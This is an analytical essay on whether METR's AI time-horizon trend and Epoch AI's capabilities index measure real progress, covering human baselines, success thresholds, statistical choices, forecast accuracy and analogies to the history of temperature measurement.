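Neither Lewis nor Witkin explains in general how a test comes to be taken for granted. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) offers a mechanism that doesn't require bad faith. Developers whose models top a leaderboard win citations, customers and public trust. Other researchers then have good reason to work on the same tasks, and their work makes the benchmark harder to ignore. The people who define a popular benchmark, especially if they can influence who adopts it, gain control over what others work on and what counts as success. Anyone can publish a rival benchmark, but well-funded institutions are best placed to turn one into a standard and profit from the results.

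Branford and Kraft analyse this using the political philosopher Iris Marion Young's account of oppression, which includes powerlessness. They define powerlessness as taking part in a practice without authority over its terms, and apply it to skilled researchers who can compete on a benchmark but have no say in what it rewards. A group working on a language with few speakers may make real advances that never appear on the prominent leaderboards, because most popular benchmarks for language models test performance in English. The group can try to raise those scores anyway, or accept that the field will treat its work as secondary.

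Critics cite more direct evidence that benchmark makers often leave out the argument for their tests' validity. Bean and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. More than half used a contested definition of what they measured or no definition, and the makers of slightly less than half reported no justification or evidence that the test measured what they said it did.

It is less clear how much of this applies to METR and Epoch AI. Branford and Kraft describe a closed cycle in which the people who decide how to evaluate AI systems also build them, but neither organization builds any. The closest case is FrontierMath, a benchmark that OpenAI commissioned from Epoch AI. According to Branford and Kraft, OpenAI and Epoch AI agreed to keep the partnership secret until OpenAI released its o3 model, and OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. That was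 a serious conflict of interest, but it concerns one benchmark and doesn't explain why forecasters trust METR's trend line.

### Arbitrary rules and real patterns

An arbitrary convention can still reveal a real pattern. Celsius could have put zero at a different temperature, and a thermometer would still show water in a kettle getting hotter. The same kind of check works on METR's unit, the time humans take to complete a task. If a different group of people had supplied the human times, each time *h* might have become *a* × *h*^*b*. The constant *a* shifts the whole trend line up or down on a log scale without changing the doubling time. The exponent *b* differs from 1 if the new group's times are proportionally closer together or further apart, and the doubling time is divided by *b*. With *b* = 0.8, a doubling time of 7 months becomes 8.75 months.

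Growth is still exponential in all these cases, and the models stay in the same order. Turning the curve into a straight line takes a more drastic change, such as replacing hours with their logarithm. METR's choice of whose time to count can therefore distort the speed of the trend considerably, but is unlikely to have created it.

Lewis accepts part of this. METR measured human times separately from the models' success, so he treats the close fit between them as an empirical finding. He thinks the fit may have more to do with people than with AI, because the time people need seems to grow exponentially as a task gets harder for them. Even so, the finding weakens the second premise. METR checked its rule for plotting models by human time, and the rule would have failed if task length had had little to do with which tasks models completed. But the critics are right that METR relied on a rule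 instead of an argument when it chose its tasks. No result of this kind could show that software tasks a program can mark are a fair sample of work, because METR excluded most other work before it tested any model.

The premise about users is true of only some of them. The AI Futures Project has argued publicly about how long a horizon an automated coder would need, and has said that perhaps no finite horizon would be enough. Much of the press coverage contains no comparable argument. Lewis also finds a weakness in the careful forecasts. Forecasters who choose a threshold, such as a one-year horizon, and extend the trend until it gets there can say that they are only following the trend in its own terms. The forecast is then connected to events in the world only through the threshold, and he finds it "a bit too convenient" to postpone the question of whether the threshold means anything.

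Chart-makers can also use Goodman's idea of entrenchment to reply. If a grouping gains its standing through a record of use in predictions, adopting and extending a series is part of how it comes to deserve trust. But METR's measure dates only from March 2025, and most of the predictions people have checked with it are about later values of the same measure. Success at those predictions would be weak evidence that it can predict anything else.

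The critics also don't need to insist that AI models form a natural kind. *Natural Kinds* (Hacking 2007) argues that some classifications are more natural than others, although natural kinds don't exist. On this view, people who draw a trend line would only have to show that their grouping is better than the alternatives. METR's comparison of human time with model success partly meets this more reasonable demand.

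### Whether better measures are possible

In a passage reproduced in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), Quine describes how people start with an inborn sense of similarity and gradually replace it with standards drawn from scientific theory. Muhammad Ali Khalidi makes the related point that researchers revise scientific categories that turn out not to match real divisions in nature. If AI measurement is at an early stage of this process, its arbitrary rules are unsurprising, and the remedy is to keep revising them.

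Lewis takes the comparison with early thermometers seriously. Mercury freezes and alcohol boils at temperatures people want to measure, and the two liquids don't expand in quite the same way, so early scales disagreed. Scientists arrived at a real scale of temperature by repeatedly correcting their instruments and theories against each other. AI systems have some advantages as test subjects, since they don't get tired and researchers can reset them. But early thermometers disagreed only slightly, while measures of AI disagree about the basic shape of the curve. Scientists could also check thermometers against the freezing and boiling points of water, but AI has very few such fixed points. For now, Lewis recommends arguing about narrower questions with evidence specific to them. For example, someone who wants to know whether AI is a major cybersecurity risk could look at incidents and insurance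 premiums.

Branford and Kraft doubt that better instruments would be enough. They say benchmarking may be "irreparably problematic" and want evaluations that are specific to each use, repeated regularly and open to challenge by the people they affect. That might be a good way to decide whether a hospital should buy a particular system, but it would give forecasters nothing to extrapolate, because results specific to each use don't form a single trend.

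Witkin thinks METR's chart cannot be fixed. The reader who challenged him in the comments, more practically, urged him to write down several predictions that METR or another group could test, such as his implied claim that the people METR timed would have finished sooner if METR had paid them differently. Witkin said he would consider it but was busy and made no promises.

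## The case that the measurements have earned their authority

The reader who pressed Witkin for testable predictions wanted him to say what would prove him wrong. METR's researchers can answer that question about their chart, because its trend might never have appeared. They had to choose a unit, but that choice didn't determine what they would find. Thomas Kwa, a main author on the 2025 paper, concedes in a METR note that timing people involved "judgement calls", but he thinks making them consistently mattered most.

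### A line that might not have appeared

METR estimates a model's time horizon without using the date the model came out. For each model it fits a curve that relates the chance of success on a task, *p*, to the time the task takes people, *t*:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*

Here α reflects the model's ability, and β reflects how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. When *p* is one half, the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is the *t* for which log₂ *t* = α/β. If α is 12 and β is 2, log₂ *t* is 6 and the horizon is 64 minutes.

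METR uses release dates only when it plots its finished time-horizon estimates. Nguyen and Fithian, who criticize much else about the method, therefore call the exponential growth "entirely empirical". Randomly shuffling the release dates of the 26 AI systems in their data would leave every time horizon unchanged, but the points would no longer fall along a line.

David Rein, a METR researcher and co-author of the paper, told the podcast host Daniel Filan in September 2025 that he had been "extremely skeptical" of plotting progress against time (*David Rein on METR Time Horizons*). He had expected more scatter because he thought progress would depend on haphazard decisions by companies, such as who got a deal for Nvidia's chips. The steadiness of the trend changed his mind, and he now thinks of it as closer to an economic model, in which competing firms keep putting in resources, than to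 an ordinary benchmark result.

Rein said his colleague Ben West drew the first version of the chart in December 2024, using only that year's models, and found a doubling time of four months. The team then added older models to see whether the trend extended backwards. Growth was still exponential, but the doubling time over the whole period was seven months. Rein called it "pretty sketchy" to fit separate lines to 10 or 15 points.

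The method doesn't produce a neat result from every dataset. When METR tried it on questions about videos, human time predicted the models' success poorly, and METR doubted the measure was sound there. A more awkward failure comes from software, METR's main subject, where OpenAI found that the price of jobs in SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming work, didn't correlate with a model's success rate. Kwa considers price a decent proxy for an engineer's hours, and says he still doesn't know why the correlation is missing.

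A straight line can also be less impressive than it looks, because anyone can straighten a rising series by choosing the right axis. The line is a discovery only if METR had independent reasons for its axis. METR did time people separately, but when Filan asked whether it had compared human time with other measures of difficulty, Rein said the team had tried some alternatives and "definitely" not all of them.

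Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's trend line holds without human time on the axis. Their statistical model estimates an ability score for each AI system and a difficulty for each task. They plotted the ability scores, after shifting and stretching the scale to match METR's chart, and the points were almost identical to METR's (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). The human times their model implies, however, differ more from METR's. They conclude that METR may be measuring ability in general while calling it a time horizon. Their result supports the trend but weakens the case for taking the hours on the axis literally.

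Kwa defends the growth rate rather than the exact time horizons. He says the most important results were that the horizon doubled every six to seven months and a forecast that it would reach a working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. He accepts that different rules for timing people could shift any horizon by a factor of more than 1.25. But the tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000, or 13.3 doublings. If METR overstated the longest times by a factor of two and shorter ones by proportionally less, the true range would be 12.3 doublings, and a doubling time of seven months would become about 7.6. Kwa also passes on a colleague's warning that most of the longer tasks have estimated rather than measured times, which could distort the apparent speed-up in 2025.

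### Two measures and one speed-up

Epoch AI's researchers defend their index, the ECI, more modestly. A benchmark can only compare models for a short time, because weak models all score close to 0% and strong ones close to 100%. The researchers therefore combine scores from around 40 benchmarks and 200 models, assuming that each model's capability is a single number. They call this assumption "over-simplified" in their introduction to the method and justify it by its results. The index ranks models plausibly and gives a longer trend than any single benchmark could. In simulated data, it also detected within two to three months that the pace of progress had doubled.

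Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Between benchmarks from different categories, the median is still 0.68. This supports summarizing a model's performance with a single number, which would describe neither mathematics nor coding well if benchmarks in the two fields ranked models in very different orders.

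Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) offers two explanations for why benchmark scores rise together. A general ability, something like IQ in people, may underlie all the scores. Or AI companies may be improving their models in many fields at once through separate efforts, such as buying training data for each. The second explanation fits Rein's economic view of the trend, and it makes extrapolation less reliable, because the scores would keep rising together only while companies kept paying for progress in every field.

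The best evidence that METR and Epoch AI are measuring something real is that their measures agree, even though their methods differ. METR times people on a fixed suite of tasks, whereas Epoch AI combines scores from existing benchmarks into the ECI. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) fitted eight types of curve to four series and checked how well each predicted later results. METR's horizon, the ECI and an index of mathematics benchmarks all showed that progress had sped up. The best fit overall was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) and one for other models, with METR's horizon on a logarithmic scale. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

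The fourth series, based on a machine learning benchmark called WeirdML, showed no speed-up. Epoch AI suggests this is because WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, and companies haven't trained them for such conditions. Epoch AI also warns that the three other series concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check answers and companies have focused their training.

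This is weaker support than three agreeing measures would normally provide. The mathematics index uses some of the same benchmarks as the ECI, so those two were likely to agree. METR's time horizon is more independent, and Epoch AI notes that when it launched the ECI, five points on the index corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon. But two series that both rise over time will usually correlate well even if they space the models differently. For example, Lewis finds a correlation of about 0.97 between ECI scores and the models' plain ranking, which contains no information about the size of the gaps between models.

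Lewis also suggests that an error shared by both measures could explain the speed-up since 2024. Benchmark makers want to distinguish between current models, so they choose problems that the best models can nearly solve. If the newer tests are more sensitive to small improvements than the older ones, steady progress will seem to speed up when models reach the newer tests.

About a quarter of the tasks in METR's suite are very short ones called SWAA, and most of the rest come from HCAST. Lewis compares a long task to a chain of short ones. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete ten in a row 35% of the time, and raising its accuracy to 95% per step lifts that to 60%. A small gain on short tasks therefore becomes a large one on long tasks, and METR's scores do start rising faster at about 25%, where the short tasks run out. For the ECI, Lewis finds that benchmarks released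 since 2024, many of which test multi-step reasoning, distinguish between models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones.

Lewis calls this evidence "far from conclusive", since a real speed-up could produce the same pattern. He also hasn't tried a more direct test, re-estimating the ECI from only the earlier or later benchmarks. His explanation seems stronger for METR than for Epoch AI, because Epoch AI's method estimates how sharply each benchmark distinguishes between models and adjusts for it, while METR's formula has no such adjustment for individual tasks. To explain the ECI's speed-up, Lewis has to suppose that the new benchmarks also changed what the index measures, by giving more weight to the reasoning that new models were good at.

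METR checked the effect of the shortest tasks and reported, in a passage quoted in *The length of horizons*, that the 2023–2025 trend without SWAA agreed with the trend since 2019. This supports the long-run slope but doesn't settle whether the trend sped up in 2024. Lewis's explanation for METR's data also requires a coincidence, that models ran out of short tasks at about the time reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI's explanation, that reasoning models improve faster, covers both series without one. If Lewis is right, AI has still been improving on both measures, but the case for a four-month doubling time instead of a seven-month one is much weaker.

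### The 2025 extrapolation a year later

A simpler test is whether METR's 2025 trend predicted later results. When METR published its paper, the best model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon of 59 minutes, according to *How to game the METR plot*. METR's doubling time since 2019 was 207 days, or just under seven months. The table extends the trend from that model's release to the releases of Claude Opus 4.5, nine months later, and Claude Opus 4.6, just over eleven months later. It also shows the faster trend that West had found first.

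| | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Opus 4.6, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted, doubling every 207 days | 2.5 hours | 3.1 hours |
| Predicted, doubling every four months | 4.6 hours | 7 hours |
| METR's measurement | 4.8 hours | 12 hours |

In less than a year, METR's headline trend was underestimating AI time horizons by a factor of almost four. On that trend, AI wouldn't have reached 12 hours until about March 2027. The faster trend was almost exactly right for Opus 4.5 and too low for Opus 4.6. Rein preferred the faster trend in September 2025, though with "very low confidence", and used it to project four hours by the end of the year, eight hours in the spring of 2026 and 16 hours in the autumn. By February, METR's measurements were ahead of that schedule.

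This is a serious problem for Kwa's defence, because he argues that the slope is reliable even if individual horizons are not. He wrote in January 2026 that the paper "did well" on the slope and on the 2030 forecast. But he also wrote in that note that time horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the paper, which implies a doubling time of 3.5 months. Even if growth had returned to the old pace after Opus 4.6, time horizons would have reached a working month in about April 2028.

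The results are still evidence that the trend wasn't an accident of the first dataset. The new models didn't exist when METR published its first trend. Their scores could have levelled off or scattered, but they kept rising, faster than METR's main forecast.

The measurements are too imprecise to test the two slopes properly. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, so both predictions fall inside it. The top of that range is 3.5 doublings above the bottom, which is about two years of progress at the old pace. Lewis notes that the intervals are widening rapidly at the lengths Opus 4.6 reached, so its 12-hour estimate is also very uncertain. The faster trend's success also doesn't rebut his argument about the longer tasks. If the same progress produces larger measured gains on those tasks, a steeper line will keep predicting well until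 METR changes the suite.

### The Keeling curve

Jacob Steinhardt (2026), in *Building technology to drive AI governance*, defends the charts for helping to make regulation possible. He argues that technical measurements have repeatedly come before effective regulation, citing the Keeling curve of atmospheric carbon dioxide as an example. He finds METR's time horizons a compelling candidate for the same role in AI, and also recommends Epoch AI's figures on training compute, which show it growing roughly four to five times a year. Steinhardt has a stake in the argument, since he works at Transluce, which builds tools for evaluating AI.

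Steinhardt admits that choosing what to measure is "less obvious" for AI than for climate. Climate scientists understood how emissions cause warming, so carbon dioxide was a natural thing to measure. Nguyen and Fithian add that a time horizon is a statistical estimate, not a direct measurement of a physical quantity. A part per million of carbon dioxide is the same proportion of the air in any decade, and any laboratory with the right equipment can check it. Few groups could repeat METR's work, which Steinhardt writes often takes person-months for a single evaluation suite.

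Another of his examples suits METR better. American regulators test cars on chassis dynamometers, which simulate the resistance of a road, and the repeatable results made fuel-efficiency standards possible. The ratings depend on test conditions that regulators chose, and drivers won't get exactly the same mileage, but buyers can still use them to compare cars because every manufacturer faces the same test. METR's horizons could earn similar trust as a way to compare AI models. That wouldn't justify extending the trend line to month-long projects, just as a car's fuel rating doesn't show how it will perform in a desert.

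### Units that began as conventions

Philosophers of measurement have defended conventions with an argument that METR, Epoch AI and Steinhardt don't make themselves. In the 1920s Hans Reichenbach asked how anyone could know that a clock ticks evenly. Comparing one tick with the next requires another clock, whose regularity is just as uncertain. He concluded that physicists have to stipulate which process counts as regular, and he called such a rule a coordinative definition because it connects an abstract quantity to something in the world. Once they have chosen a clock, whether a pendulum keeps time with it is a matter of fact. In the same way, METR can stipulate that a task's length is the time it takes people, and then discover whether AI progress is steady on that scale.

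Bas van Fraassen argued in *Scientific Representation* (2008) that we can't settle what a quantity is before working out how to measure it, because each answer depends on the other. Eran Tal's work on standard time shows that scientists still have choices to make after they agree on a definition. The official second refers to an ideal caesium atom that no real clock can match exactly. Timekeepers compare many clocks, model their errors and keep adjusting how much weight each clock gets. On Tal's account, they partly discover and partly maintain the regularity of standard time.

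If these philosophers are right, the critics can't dismiss METR's trend simply because METR chose the unit. But Reichenbach's argument doesn't establish that one-second tasks and ten-hour tasks measure the same ability. That question is more like whether a thermometer for ice and one for furnaces measure the same quantity, which scientists needed evidence to answer.

In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), which Filan brought up in his interview with Rein, Hasok Chang describes how thermometers earned their authority. Early thermometer makers needed a fixed point, something that was always the same temperature, but they couldn't confirm that anything was without a thermometer. Filan mentions early proposals such as the hottest day of summer. Boiling water worked better, but one early thermometer had separate marks for mild and vehement boiling. One investigator removed the air from water to find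 its true boiling point, and found that the water could get well above 100 °C before it boiled. The steam above the water turned out to be much steadier, so scientists used that instead.

In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault tested thermometers without relying on any theory of heat, by checking whether instruments of the same type agreed with one another. Mercury thermometers failed this test at high temperatures because different kinds of glass expand differently, while air thermometers did better. Lord Kelvin then defined temperature by the work an ideal heat engine could do, so the definition didn't depend on any particular fluid. Chang argues that scientists began with a rough convention and used it to find its flaws.

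Nguyen and Fithian did something like Regnault's work when they used METR's own data to find the flat stretch in its scale between about 2 and 30 minutes. Some models' corrected horizons fell outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. The rest of the scale needed little correction, which is encouraging. But METR's tasks go up to only about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that longer ones will follow the same pattern.

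AI researchers don't yet have an equivalent of Kelvin's theory, though Toby Ord has proposed a simple law that could have served as a start. As Rein described it to Filan, the law assumes that an AI system has a constant chance of making a fatal mistake for each minute that the task would take a person. Its chance of success on a task of length *t* is then 2^(−*t*/*h*), where *h* is its 50% time horizon. Doubling the horizon would mean that the AI makes fatal mistakes half as often, which would give METR's unit a meaning beyond the tasks in its suite.

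The law also makes testable predictions. It puts the 80% horizon at 0.32 times the 50% horizon, or 19 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is fairly close to the 15 minutes METR reported. But it also implies that a model with a 50% horizon of 15 minutes would succeed on 91% of 2-minute tasks and only 25% of 30-minute tasks, whereas Nguyen and Fithian found that success barely changes across that range for models of about this ability. METR's logistic curve also fits the data better, though Rein isn't sure how much that should count against a simpler model.

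Lewis sees another possible starting point in scaling laws, which relate the computation used in training to how well a model predicts text. These laws are quite regular, but better prediction doesn't translate into ability in any simple way.

Temperature also had an advantage that AI might lack even with a better theory, because publishing a temperature scale doesn't change how hot water has to be to boil. Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* argues that AI measurements "are not external to the objects being measured", because the same commercial pressures shape the models and the tests. AI companies can also train their models on any task that a program can grade. Kwa concludes that a test maker who wants to avoid overestimating AI's real-world performance has to build more realistic tasks than the ones the companies use for training.

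## Task suites and human baselines in METR's time horizon

To measure a time horizon, METR needs realistic tasks and an estimate of how long each one takes a person. It gets the estimates by paying professionals to attempt the tasks, typically about four people per task. Many disputes about the time horizon chart concern who those people were and how METR used their times.

### From tasks to a time horizon

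METR's current suite has 228 tasks: 157 from HCAST, five from RE-Bench, and 66 very short tasks called SWAA. In one example from METR's original paper, which takes a person about three seconds, the model has to pick out the shell script from a list of four file names. A nine-minute example is to find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour one is to make a program for testing trading strategies run about 30 times faster. A program scores every attempt, and for tasks that allow partial scores, METR sets a threshold for success.

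METR's human times come from people it calls baseliners. It describes them on its website as skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They have about five years' relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as possible. For the original paper, METR collected more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. Of the 558 attempts on HCAST tasks, 286 (51%) succeeded.

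METR leaves out failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* times. If two baseliners finish a task in 40 and 160 minutes, the geometric mean is 80 minutes and the ordinary average is 100. One very slow person raises the geometric mean less than the ordinary average. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable times, for example because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate.

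Each AI model then attempts each task several times, typically six to eight. Many tasks belong to families of similar tasks, so METR weights each one by 1 divided by the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated ones. Finally, METR fits its success curve, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*, to each model's results, with *t* in minutes. Solving for *t* gives the horizon at any success rate:

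*t* = 2^((α − log(*p* / (1 − *p*))) / β)

Suppose a model has α = 6 and β = 0.8. At 50% success the logarithm is zero, so the horizon is 2^(6/0.8), or about 181 minutes. At 80% success the logarithm is log 4, or about 1.386, and the horizon is 2^((6 − 1.386)/0.8), or about 54 minutes. The table compares this model with another that has the same 50% horizon but a flatter curve.

| Success rate | Horizon with α = 6, β = 0.8 | Horizon with α = 4.5, β = 0.6 |
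|---|---|---|
| 50% | 181 minutes | 181 minutes |
| 80% | 54 minutes | 36 minutes |
| 95% | 14 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 99% | 3.4 minutes | 54 seconds |

The two models would appear at the same height on METR's main chart, but someone who needed 99% reliability could give tasks almost four times as long to the model with the steeper curve.

### The 50% bar

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected to METR's headline figure in May 2026, when the measurement for Claude Mythos Preview reached 16 hours. He called the 50% level arbitrary and argued that the key problem with generative AI has been reliability, which a chart requiring only 50% success doesn't address. He also rejected the claim that Mythos had "broken" the chart by solving nearly everything in the suite, arguing that the tasks would leave plenty of room for improvement if METR required 80%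 or 95% success.

METR's researchers accept much of this. In his METR note on limitations, Kwa writes that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, and that a 50% horizon of a given length doesn't mean people can delegate every shorter task. METR says it can't yet measure horizons at very high reliability. Kwa estimates that a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of lengths, more than the whole current suite contains. The share of faulty tasks would also have to be far below 1%. If 2% were impossible to pass, even a perfect model would score 98%, and METR would estimate its 99% horizon as zero.

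METR also expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend, because its 50% and 80% trends are very similar. This is weak evidence, since METR calculates each model's two horizons from the same α and β. If every model had the same β, the two horizons would always grow at the same rate. Kwa concedes that the 80% horizon isn't a fully independent estimate, and that a model can lower its 80% horizon by improving on much harder tasks.

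*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), which Alexander Barry wrote for METR, shows that a model's 50% horizon can fall when its results improve. Barry altered the results of Claude Opus 4.6 so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and METR's formula can only account for these failures by flattening the whole curve, which raises the estimate at 50% and lowers it at 80%.

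Marcus is right that METR has no real evidence about 95% or 99% success. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% mostly delays the forecast dates. In METR's original paper, 80% horizons were about one-fifth as long as 50% horizons, a gap of 2.3 doublings. At four months per doubling, models would reach any given task length at 80% success about nine months after reaching it at 50%.

At the length of its 50% time horizon, a model may succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others. METR reports that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who knew which tasks GPT-5 always completed could hand those over with some confidence, but its time horizon doesn't show which ones they are.

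Jonas Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, separates two meanings of the 80% horizon. The "typical" horizon is the length at which a model has an 80% chance on a task of average difficulty for its length. The "marginal" horizon is the length at which it would complete 80% of randomly chosen tasks. The marginal horizon is shorter because some tasks are much harder than their length suggests. For one model, apparently Claude Opus 4.5, Moss estimated a typical horizon of about 110 minutes and a marginal one of 5 minutes. METR's figure was 42 minutes. A reply from METR's side explained that METR's method is closer to the marginal version, but couldn't account for Moss's 5-minute estimate.

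Marcus's demand for 95% success would also be hard for people to meet, since METR's baseliners failed nearly half of their HCAST attempts. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes replacing the fixed threshold with the baseliners' success rate, so that a model's horizon is the longest task length at which it is more reliable than they are. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period.

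METR has generally played down its data on human reliability, because the baseliners had poor incentives to complete long tasks. If people gave up on long tasks they could have finished, a model could overtake them without being very reliable. The title of a related post, *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, gives Claude a horizon of more than 800,000 years. The post acknowledges that the horizon estimates are "quite sensitive to the baselines" and argues for better baselines.

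### How far each choice moves a horizon

Kwa, Barry and the pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler have each estimated how METR's choices affect its results. METR treats the time humans take on each task as exact, although some of these times come from very few attempts and others are estimates. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, posted on 29 November 2026, accounted for this uncertainty when estimating the horizons, and their confidence intervals became 14% wider.

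| Change to METR's method | Effect on 50% horizons | Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average instead of geometric mean | Human times rise about 25%, so horizons rise too | Kwa, METR |
| Count failed human attempts | 28–47% longer | ErnestScribbler |
| Assume an error in all human times as large as the spread between people | 2.3 times longer or shorter | ErnestScribbler |
| Cap human times at 8 hours | 10–15% shorter for recent models | Barry, METR |
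| Correct for random error in human times | About 30% shorter for leading models, with 0–60% possible | Barry, METR |
| Use another reasonable success curve | Up to 35% shorter for recent models | Barry, METR |
| Draw a different sample of tasks | Often up to twice as long or half as long | Barry, METR |

The changes to the human times have opposite effects. Suppose two baseliners finish a task in 40 and 160 minutes and another gives up after three hours. METR would record 80 minutes, the geometric mean of the two successful times. If the person who gave up would have needed at least 180 minutes, the geometric mean of all three is at least about 105 minutes. Kwa's reason for leaving out failed attempts is that baseliners often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty, so giving up after three hours doesn't always show that a task takes longer than that.

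Random error has the opposite effect on leading models. A task can rank among the longest because its baseliners were unusually slow or an expert overestimated its length. Barry estimates that 80% of single attempts are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. If a five-hour task has a recorded time of ten hours, a model that completes it gets credit for a ten-hour task. Applying Barry's 30% reduction on top of ErnestScribbler's increase would leave a leading model's horizon between 10% shorter and 3% longer than METR's figure. This is only a rough guide because the two analyses use different methods, but it suggests that METR's figures are not obviously too high or too low.

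Witkin calls METR's sample of baseliners far too small and biased to represent software engineers in general. Most of the 140 engineers who attempted HCAST tasks came through the professional networks of METR's employees, and he estimates that each task had about three successful attempts. He also objects that paying baseliners $50 to $100 an hour rewarded slow work.

The bonuses partly answer this objection. On top of hourly pay, METR paid the fastest successful baseliner a bonus equal to the hourly rate multiplied by the average time everyone spent on the task. Taking 25% longer than average would earn someone extra pay worth a quarter of the bonus, so it would be worthwhile only if it lowered their chance of winning the bonus by less than 25 percentage points. Someone who expected to be fastest had good reason to hurry, but someone who expected to lose could earn more by working slowly.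 Witkin may therefore be right that the human times are too long. But the hourly pay and the bonus both grow in proportion to task length, so the incentive to work slowly should be about equally strong on short and long tasks.

A time horizon depends heavily on who sets the human baseline. METR found that on a small set of its internal coding jobs, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the engineers who maintained the code. If that ratio held in general, a 12-hour horizon based on contractors' times would be 40 minutes to 2.4 hours based on maintainers' times. METR also acknowledges that its human times probably overstate how long an expert would take, since baseliners know less about each task than someone doing similar work in their own job.

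The small number of tasks is a separate problem. In *How to game the METR plot*, Shashwat Goel counted only 14 tasks in the original suite that took people between one and four hours, the range that mattered most for the leading models of late 2025. Each additional success therefore raises a model's pass rate in that range by about seven percentage points.

Barry found a similar problem at longer lengths. When he used only METR's private tasks, most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 5–10%, but the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to just over 7. The drop came almost entirely from excluding RE-Bench, whose tasks are public. On four of these tasks, the previous model, Opus 4.5, had a success rate of 0–50%, while Opus 4.6 had a rate of 86–100%. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks. Barry suspects the result shows how much a few tasks can matter.

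Barry's check also partly addresses Witkin's suspicion that models had memorized solutions, but it excluded only the 28 HCAST tasks whose statements and solutions METR lists as public. Witkin's estimate was much higher, with public solutions for almost a third of the HCAST task families he could identify in the original suite.

METR's horizon estimates are least certain for models that complete nearly all of the tasks in its suite, because METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks that it completes. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. He quotes METR researcher David Rein as saying that "when we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could be real or a statistical artifact.

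### Errors that shift the line and errors that bend it

Whether these errors matter for forecasts depends on which tasks they affect. Suppose the longest horizon rises from 1 hour to 16 hours in 16 months, which is four doublings, or one every four months. The table shows how errors in the human times would change that doubling time.

| Error in the human times | True horizons | Doublings in 16 months | Doubling time |
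|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 hour to 16 hours | 4 | 4 months |
| METR's times are twice the true times for all tasks | 30 minutes to 8 hours | 4 | 4 months |
| METR's times are twice the true times for the longest tasks only | 1 hour to 8 hours | 3 | 5.3 months |
| METR's times are half the true times for the longest tasks only | 1 hour to 32 hours | 5 | 3.2 months |

If human baseline times are wrong by the same factor on every task, the slope of the trend doesn't change, but if that factor grows with task length, the trend line bends. Paying baseliners by the hour, which Witkin criticizes, could therefore make every horizon too long without affecting the doubling time.

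As Kwa argued, errors in the times of the longest tasks hardly matter over the full period since 2019. But they do matter for the faster trend since 2024, which some forecasters prefer, as Kwa's colleague Tom Cunningham warned. That trend covers far fewer doublings, so one fewer would change it a great deal. When METR introduced Time Horizon 1.1, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and the other 26 times were estimates.

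Barry found that random error in the human times had little effect on the 50% horizons of models released before Opus 4.5, so correcting for it would mainly lower the end of the trend. In the example, a 15% cut to the final horizon would lengthen the doubling time from 4 months to about 4.2, and a 30% cut would lengthen it to 4.6. The largest reduction he couldn't rule out, 60%, would lengthen it to six months, close to METR's original figure of seven. Overstated times on long tasks could therefore explain part of the apparent acceleration, but probably only a small part.

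ErnestScribbler's results are more reassuring about the trend, because the doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, including those that counted failed attempts. But ErnestScribbler also points out a possible bias that can't be tested with the available data. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest baseliners, the human times for long tasks would be too short, and the true trend would be steeper than METR's.

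This possibility has some support. METR says that the baseliners on software tasks had more experience than those on machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, so skill did vary with the kind of task. Leaving out failed attempts could have a similar effect even if METR assigned people at random. If only the best engineers finish a very hard task, only their times count toward its recorded length.

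More careful statistics can't fully make up for the missing information. Moss fitted four reasonable growth models to the Time Horizon 1.1 data and found that they fitted about equally well. The models gave similar estimates of past progress but very different forecasts.

### Why equal multiples of time are not equal gains

Even with perfect human times, METR's formula would still assume that difficulty rises in a straight line with log₂ *t*. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption by putting a flexible curve, *f*, in place of the line. The curve could be steep in some places and flat in others but could never go down:

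log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β *f*(log₂ *t*)

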